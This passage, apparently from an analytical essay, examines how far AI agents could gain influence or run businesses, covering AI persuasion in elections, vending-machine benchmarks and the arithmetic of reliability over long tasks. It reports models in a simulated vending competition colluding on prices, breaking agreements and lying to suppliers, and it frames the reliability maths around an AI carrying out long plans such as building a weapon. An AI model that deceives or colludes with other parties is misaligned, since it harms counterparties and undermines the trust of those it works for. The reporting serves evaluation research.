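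An agent trying to influence a country also has to get people to listen. The researchers paid their participants, who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation. As a hypothetical example, if a campaign got 1% of voters to talk to its AI and 2% of those changed their vote, it would change 0.02% of votes. In Florida in 2000, that would have been about 1,200 people, enough to reverse the presidential result, but it would change the result of very few other elections.

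In this calculation, doubling the audience helps as much as doubling the effect of each conversation. AI has a large advantage in audience size because it can hold thousands of conversations at once, whereas the canvassers had each held around 10,000 in their whole careers. But rivals can also use AI, and voters may ignore all of them.

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so the companies that run popular ones already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the same AI, its supplier could favour some campaigns by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. This influence would come from controlling a service that people depend on, so the supplier would not need a more persuasive AI than anyone else's.

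### AI in charge of a shop

Running a business combines influence over people with hundreds of small decisions whose effects build up over months. Researchers often test AI by having it run a vending machine, one of the simplest businesses. In the original *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated machine to manage. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. It then sent an emergency email about unauthorised fees charged after the closure.

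Andon Labs, the company behind the test, also put AI in charge of real shops, most famously in Project Vend, which it ran with Anthropic. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the AI could find suppliers and handle requests, but the first phase made no profit because of accumulated mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. The second phase went better, but by then the shop had a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional AI agents in other roles, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from greater ability.

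At a newspaper's office, one AI ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reported that they started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. This is a poor test of Barak and Edelman's AI chief executive, since the business failed because of basic errors long before sophisticated strategy could matter.

Later models did much better in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a harder version of the test, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a simulated year. In a July 2026 version where three models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That balance is not directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate, because competition lowers everyone's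 profits.

Opus 5 won partly by deceiving the other models. The models could email one another under false names, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 went further, breaking 11 agreements and lying to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). A real company that did this could face lawsuits and run out of partners, so some of the gain may be possible only in a simulation that ends after a year. More capable models have not been consistently more deceptive. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than several earlier models and that Claude Fable 5 was a step back.

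A larger test shows how much the models still differ. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models each manage 20 simulated machines for 180 days, with customer demand based on real sales records. Each restocking visit cost money, and orders took three days to arrive. The researchers also wrote a simple program that set stock levels from the last 30 days of sales, restocked weekly and tried small price changes.

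| Manager | Final assets (thousand yuan, starting from 40) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Simple program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

Four of the five models would have earned more by following the simple program's rules. They could have avoided many of their mistakes without any foresight. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 unsold in the warehouse. DeepSeek's model paid 35 yuan for a visit to add four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous visit. The models also showed little sign of learning from results, since their assets grew more slowly on average near the end than near the beginning.

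GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, but it too could have done better. Rearranging its chosen products among its machines would have noticeably raised their expected value. No person took the test, so the results do not show how the best model compares with a skilled manager.

The returns look very different in relative and absolute terms. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek's model and increased its assets by less than three times as much, which in relative terms looks like steeply diminishing returns. In absolute terms, it cost only about $240 more and brought in an extra 175,000 yuan, or roughly $25,000, so an owner would easily choose it over DeepSeek's model.

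### When small gains in reliability add up

A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes can sometimes complete much longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task in which each step succeeds with probability p and a single mistake ruins everything. The chance of completing n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

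n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For small error rates, this length is about 0.69 divided by the chance of a mistake at each step, so making mistakes ten times rarer allows a task about ten times longer. The table compares this with the earlier example of a forecaster whose errors double every month.

| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps completed half the time | Forecaster's starting error, as a share of the tolerance | Prediction horizon in months |
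|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 1/1,000 | 10.0 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1/10,000 | 13.3 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1/100,000 | 16.6 |

Barak and Edelman use the same arithmetic to argue that long tasks are hard to train on. In a task of 1,000 steps, cutting the chance of a dead end at each step from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate from almost zero to about 37%.

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could carry out a task that required neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named the words one at a time and asked for a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for much longer. These models had to answer without reasoning first, and even the best of them was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns.

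Models that reasoned before answering did far better. Given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5 would have been right on 99.99% of steps and Claude Sonnet 4 on 99.95%. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two models, even though GPT-5 could complete tasks five times as long.

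The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays constant. In the experiment, that chance rose for models that did not reason first, partly because having their own earlier mistakes in the record made them more likely to make new ones. The researchers confirmed this by planting wrong answers in the record. The formula also assumes that nobody can correct a mistake. In a business, a wasted restocking visit costs money but does not end the company, so a manager with a 1% error rate can last far longer than 69 decisions.

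The reliability formula therefore fits tasks with known steps, where the main danger is the agent's own errors and a single error ruins the task. Examples are doing a long calculation that nobody checks and keeping a secret through hundreds of conversations. The logarithmic formula fits plans that depend on the state of a chaotic system at a distant date, when the agent cannot take new measurements before then. A single project can involve both. An AI might build a weapon through thousands of reliable steps and still be unable to predict how a government would respond to it a year later.

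Plans that depend on other people can also fail however reliable the agent is. Suppose each step fails 1% of the time because someone breaks a promise or falls ill, whatever the agent does. If the agent also makes a mistake on 1% of steps, it will complete a plan of about 34 steps half the time. Making a tenth as many mistakes raises this to 63 steps, and another tenfold reduction raises it only to 68. An agent that never made a mistake would still fail half the time on a plan of 69 steps, unless it could replace the people who let it down.
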